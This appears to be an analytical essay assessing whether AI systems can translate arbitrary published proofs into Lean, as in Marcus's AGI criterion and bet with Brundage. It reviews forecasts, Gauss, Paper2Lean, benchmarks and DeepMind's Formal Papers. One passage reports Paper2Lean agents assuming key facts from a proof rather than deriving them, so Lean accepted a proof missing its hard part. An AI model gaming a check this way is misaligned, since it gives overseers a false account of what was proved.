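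A judge may also have to decide what counts as one system, since Armstrong's agents run on several different models. Marcus and Brundage accept some tailoring, because nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without having seen a film, but they exclude a "completely bespoke system designed for a single task". General-purpose models with a set of instruction files would probably be acceptable. A stricter judge could object that if a bundle of models counts as one system, then so does a film-watching program connected to a proof converter, which is roughly what Marcus wanted to exclude from the Musk offer. This question affects who wins either bet, but anyone judging the proof criterion by itself can ignore it.

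Some people think the task is too hard to be a test of human-level intelligence. Early in the 75 percent market, one trader argued that an average mathematics PhD couldn't convert an arbitrary proof. Another agreed ("I certainly couldn't") but didn't think the question was unfair, because Marcus wasn't claiming to match human abilities exactly. The criterion works as a prediction about AI whether or not people can do the task, but failure would be weaker evidence about AGI than success. Marcus defined AGI by comparison with a person, and no one person could convert 20 papers from 20 areas in ten weeks, so an AI that failed might still be as general as we are.

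### Forecasts

Traders and forecasters have expected AI to succeed for some time. On the 75 percent market, the price was 70 percent in September 2024, 82 percent in April 2025 and 83 percent later that year. The Metaculus question, which keeps Marcus's word "arbitrary" and doesn't mention a 75 percent mark in its title, stood at 85 percent in December 2024 and 90 percent a month later. The 85 percent figure was the median of 127 forecasts. Their mean was about 75 percent, so some forecasters must have been far more doubtful.

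The gap between the two sites may have little to do with mathematics. Manifold's traders tie up their play money until the question resolves. Someone who bought at 83 percent in 2025 and turned out to be right would gain about 20 percent over more than four years, which gives traders little reason to push the price higher.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning, while forecasters on a related question gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's five 2022 tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because the bet ends two years earlier and Brundage needs AI to complete eight of ten tasks, including at least one of the three at prize level. If AI completes only one of those three, it must also complete all seven others, including the proofs.

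In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't assess the tasks one by one, so it is unclear whether he had compared recent proof conversions with the 20-paper test.

### Evidence of generality

The day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or it could be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a domain where a program can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever". He thought nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the model's architecture or the failure rate. According to Proofs and Prompts, the company did report that its models spent three hours on the average result,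 but one cannot infer from that figure how many attempts failed. The 20-paper test would answer the complaint about the failure rate, provided the judges chose the papers in advance and counted every failure. It would not directly measure performance outside mathematics.

Marcus came closer to choosing between the two possibilities in November, after Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, since the AI had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. His main argument was that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib's more than two million lines, which hundreds or thousands of people had built up over years.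 Medicine, business and robotics, he argued, have no comparable tools and are difficult to verify formally. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of special-purpose computing that did not carry over to much else.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker than the point about tools. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models Armstrong uses to write Lean are general-purpose, and anyone can also ask them for a legal brief. Their reliability in Lean may not carry over to the brief, since there is no kernel to reject bad drafts. Marcus and Brundage seem to have allowed for this by requiring eight of their ten tasks before they would call the result "strong evidence for the G" in AGI.

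However, converting a paper includes some work that no kernel checks. The AI has to work out what the author meant, choose definitions and write statements that match. If it does this without help and follows the published argument, a pass is evidence that it read carefully where Lean could not correct it. If people supply the statements and the judges accept any valid proof, a pass mostly shows that AI can search for proofs when a program checks its answers, which Marcus already grants.

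## What AI systems have converted, from Gauss in 2025 to whole papers in 2026

When Marcus wrote the criterion in 2022, the leading experiment was by Wu and colleagues. Their models translated the statements of competition problems, without the proofs, and got a quarter of them right. People had to check the translations by hand, a method that *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes as reliable but too labor-intensive to use at scale.

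### Famous theorems

In September 2025 the company Math Inc released a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, written mostly by its agent Gauss. The prime number theorem estimates how many primes are below a given number, and the strong version puts a tight limit on the error. The proof has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, including the complex analysis it relies on. Math Inc says that the work took a few weeks and that people provided scaffolding and reviewed key lemmas and strategies. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) adds that experts built and repeatedly refined the software around the model.

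This result provides little evidence about whether AI can convert arbitrary proofs, because the theorem is more than a century old, many textbooks prove it, and experts supplied part of the plan. It did show that an agent could keep a thousand connected results consistent, which converting any long paper requires.

In February 2026 Gauss finished the project Lee describes, in which people had begun formalizing Viazovska's proof on sphere packing in dimension 8. The proof is recent research, so this was a harder test than a textbook theorem, but people had already written definitions and worked out a route through the argument. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish finding a Lean proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean from translating a whole text, including its statements. The 8-dimensional result is mostly evidence about the first task, which is easier.

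Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem from the published paper alone. This is much closer to what Marcus asked for, because nobody had prepared this particular proof for formalization. But Math Inc chose the paper, and it is closely related to the one Gauss had just finished. Viazovska and four coauthors adapted her method to dimension 24, and the main theorem has the same form with a different dimension and density. The risk of mistranslating the main theorem was therefore lower than it would be with an unfamiliar paper.

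Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, is far larger than that of the 8-dimensional case, but in both projects mathematicians supplied the target statements and stayed involved. Claude needed eleven days and six billion output tokens, according to Jana and colleagues. Expert reviewers found it good at repairing individual proofs but poor at choosing definitions and fitting the parts together. An AI converting an arbitrary paper may have to do the last two without help.

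*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of OpenAI's October results have Lean versions. Producing Lean versions of AI's own new proofs is a different task from converting the existing literature, because the developer controls both the written proof and the code.

### Whole papers

By October 2026 a mathematician with a few subscriptions could convert a long paper in a day or two. Armstrong lists these results from the previous two to three weeks, all of them with collaborators:

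| Theorem or paper | Authors of the original | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | others | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further regularity theorems for fluid flow | others | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | Armstrong and Vicol | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Paper on nearly symmetric fluid flows | Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
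| Paper on high-contrast homogenization | Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher | not given | 381,000 |

He also mentions two other papers of his own that he had formalized but not yet posted. The formalization of one takes over a million lines. In April, he had not expected to be formalizing his own articles by the end of the year.

The speed is impressive, and after the 145-page paper, it is hard to argue that length alone is still a barrier. The paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol may be better evidence for the criterion, though, because other people wrote it and it appeared only in September 2026, so no model could have seen an existing Lean version during training.

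But Armstrong chose every project on the list, all from his own area of analysis, where he knows how the results should be stated. Several projects also need the same background theory, which probably makes each one easier than it would be for a newcomer to the field. The list includes only finished projects, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. Even among these, the high-contrast paper is formalized only with restrictions.

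*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a fixed set of 20 papers, the same number as in the Brundage bet. Agents take a PDF of each paper, extract the definitions and theorems, write them in Lean, compare them with the source, and then prove the theorems. The base model was GPT-5.6-Terra, which was not the strongest model available by then. All 20 projects compiled, under rules that forbade placeholders and added axioms. The agents used between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper, averaging about 111 million, not counting a final stage that shortens the proofs.

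Four optimization specialists then compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two of them reading each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7 percent. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 497 items, which would mean 24 errors rather than 21.) The Lean statements for thirteen papers had no errors, and those for four others contained most of the errors. Before releasing the code, Bai and colleagues corrected all the errors they had found.

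Some of the risk comes from a deliberate exception to the rule that statements stay frozen. If repeated attempts at a proof fail and the planning agent identifies a missing assumption, the system may add that assumption to the theorem. This is fine when another part of the paper makes clear that the assumption is intended. In one unacceptable case, the agents assumed key facts from the proof instead of deriving them. Lean accepted the result, and only a reader who compared it with the paper could see that the hard part of the proof was missing.

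Bai and colleagues' perfect compilation record on 20 papers is not equivalent to passing the 20-paper test. The papers they converted are all about optimization, and most concern methods that speed up an algorithm by giving it a kind of momentum. Before converting any of them, the team built a support library from part of a standard optimization book and some earlier formalizations. That library could serve all 20 papers, but papers from different areas might each need their own. The Brundage bet reduces this problem by admitting only papers close to an existing library, but a fair panel would probably not let the developer build a library around papers the developer had already seen.

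The library may also explain why the code is so short, at about 270 lines per page of the original papers. The code for Armstrong's 145-page paper has almost 1,900 lines per page, and the agents probably had to build more of the theory themselves.

Paper2Lean's score also depends on who may correct the statements. It has 20 successes in one field with the specialists' repairs, which the Brundage bet does not forbid, and 13 without them if every item counts. A judge who looked only at main theorems might count a number in between, since an error in a minor lemma would matter only if the main theorem depended on it.

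### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are a useful check on lists of successes because they also count failures. AutoformBench, from Cabannes and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT courses. The team chose theorems with challenging proofs that Mathlib does not directly cover, so the AI has to build the missing theory. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote the formal statements, and other experts reviewed them. For each task, the AI gets the statement, the relevant part of the source with its proof, and up to $200 of computing. A task counts as solved only if the AI proves every part without changing the statements or adding axioms.

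| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 341 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

These scores are slightly out of date. In October Armstrong was using Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any Claude model in the table. The budget is also small compared with the roughly $50,000 per paper that Marcus and Brundage suggest, so the table doesn't show what the best system could do with the money the bet allows.

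The failures are concentrated in the same tasks. All the models solved a common set of 129 tasks, none solved 59 others, and GPT-6 Astra failed only one task that another model solved. Repeating a run rarely helped. When Cabannes and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on 72 of the tasks, it solved 43 or 44 each time and 45 in total. Within a run, feedback from Lean is essential. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 tasks when it could test and revise its code, but only 6 when it had a single try and no tools. So an agent can recover from many small mistakes, but if it still can't finish a proof, starting again is unlikely to help. A panel of judges should therefore expect a few papers to remain unconverted even after repeated attempts.

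An experiment by Cabannes and colleagues bears directly on Davis's idea that the criterion tests reading. They removed the source text, including its proof, and left the formal statements. Claude Opus 5 solved 200 tasks without the text and 204 with it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 133 without it and 136 with it. Neither difference is statistically significant. Once someone has written the statement in Lean, these models hardly need the published proof. This may be less true of new research, because Cabannes and colleagues attribute the result to how much mathematics the models already know, and a model is more likely to know a proof from a course than one from a recent preprint.

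Jana and colleagues test whether AI can write the statements, which AutoformBench doesn't. They use 771 theorems with proofs for which no Lean version was available online. Most of the material comes from theorems with long proofs in the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and the rest from a textbook on logic. Each input is a self-contained passage of ordinary mathematical text, not a paper. A Lean theorem counts as semantically correct only if it states exactly what the original states, without extra assumptions or missing conditions.

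Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, managed this on 41.9 percent of the items with up to four attempts each, and OpenAI's Codex on 34.1 percent. Adding AIProver as a tool raised the rates to 79.8 and 62.4 percent. AIProver by itself, which runs on an open model, reached 36.7 percent. An attempt costs $1.55 with Claude Code, $0.85 with Codex and $0.32 with AIProver alone. The size of the improvement suggests that more is feasible than general-purpose agents achieve without special tools, and the Brundage bet is about what is feasible.

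Even so, a system that fails on one passage in five after four attempts is far from 20 successes out of 20. The four-attempt figure also overstates the system's performance, because Lean can't identify which of the four versions states the result correctly. A high rate of correct statements wouldn't show that the proofs follow the published arguments, and Jana and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to check this.

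Results on ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples that Jana and colleagues cite, are far below Paper2Lean's 95.7 percent. The best agent's Lean statements compiled 61.8 percent of the time but matched the original only 11.2 percent of the time. Some of the gap probably reflects Paper2Lean's prepared library and repeated comparisons with the source, and Paper2Lean's items include definitions and simple lemmas as well as difficult theorems. With results this far apart, a rate from one set of papers may not hold for "arbitrary" ones.

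### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

The broadest evidence is a collection of AI-written formalizations that Google DeepMind put on GitHub in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that an outside count on 5 December found 27,939 papers. Google's Gemini 4 model did nearly all of the work. The papers cover mathematics and computer science, and most come from arXiv. Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, reports that 94 percent date from 2020 or later. The catalog has sections going back to before 1500, but 19 of its 42 repositories contain no papers yet.

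No earlier project is nearly as varied. Armstrong's results could reflect one expert's skill in one field, but nobody could have guided an AI through tens of thousands of papers in the same way. The project also has a shared library of definitions and theorems, which could make many more papers feasible to convert for the 20-paper test.

Lean's kernel has accepted every formalization, and none contains a `sorry`. But some depend on theorems that the project adds as axioms and calls megatheorems. Each paper's records list them, so a judge can at least find them.

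The larger uncertainty is whether the Lean statements match the papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* carries a warning on its site that this match, the wording of the megatheorems and the remarks on each paper "remain experimental and require human verification". An article in Chinese, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), notes that the records are labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that an AI agent did the review and the project had not yet contacted the papers' authors. This is a much weaker check than the one in Paper2Lean, where specialists found errors in 7 of 20 papers after AI agents had approved the statements.

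The project has drawn most attention for the 1,109 records, about 4 percent, that have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". In these, the AI found that an important claim, as it had written it in Lean, was false. 新智元 describes one such case, a paper on Bayesian learning that assumes a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave a counterexample, a function that gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. It then added the missing condition and proved a corrected version.

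Not every flagged paper has such an easy repair. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a Czech news item by miho, describes a 2026 conference paper that adds a rule to a system of proof rules to make it more powerful. According to the AI's report, the new rule already follows from the old ones, so adding it doesn't make the system more powerful. The report contains objections to three claims but no repair.

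Each flag on these 1,109 papers reflects either an author's mistake or a failed conversion, and only someone who understands the paper can tell which. Radar Digital reports that Google DeepMind itself lists unstated assumptions, mathematical conventions and the AI's mistranslations as possible causes besides errors in the papers, and miho adds that the AI may have worked from an outdated version of a paper. By miho's count, another 75 percent of the papers have less serious remarks, such as differences in wording between the paper and the Lean version. Many of these are presumably harmless, but a strict judge would have to read them.

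According to Noles, 2.1 percent of the mathematics papers have flags, compared with 5.9 percent of the computer science papers. If every paper belongs to one field or the other, these figures imply that only about half of the collection is mathematics. A judge who drew 20 mathematics papers at random from the collection would have roughly a one in three chance of drawing at least one with a flag.

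The total of 27,939 includes only papers that made it into the collection, so the other 96 percent is not a success rate. Calculating one would also require the number of papers that Gemini 4 attempted and could not finish. It finished 93 percent if it attempted 30,000 papers, but only 28 percent if it attempted 100,000. How Google DeepMind selected the papers matters just as much. The collection has 4,837 papers from 2025, a small part of what mathematicians and computer scientists posted on arXiv that year. If those papers were a random sample, they would be strong evidence that AI can convert arbitrary proofs, but a sample that favored short papers, or papers close to Mathlib, would be much weaker evidence.
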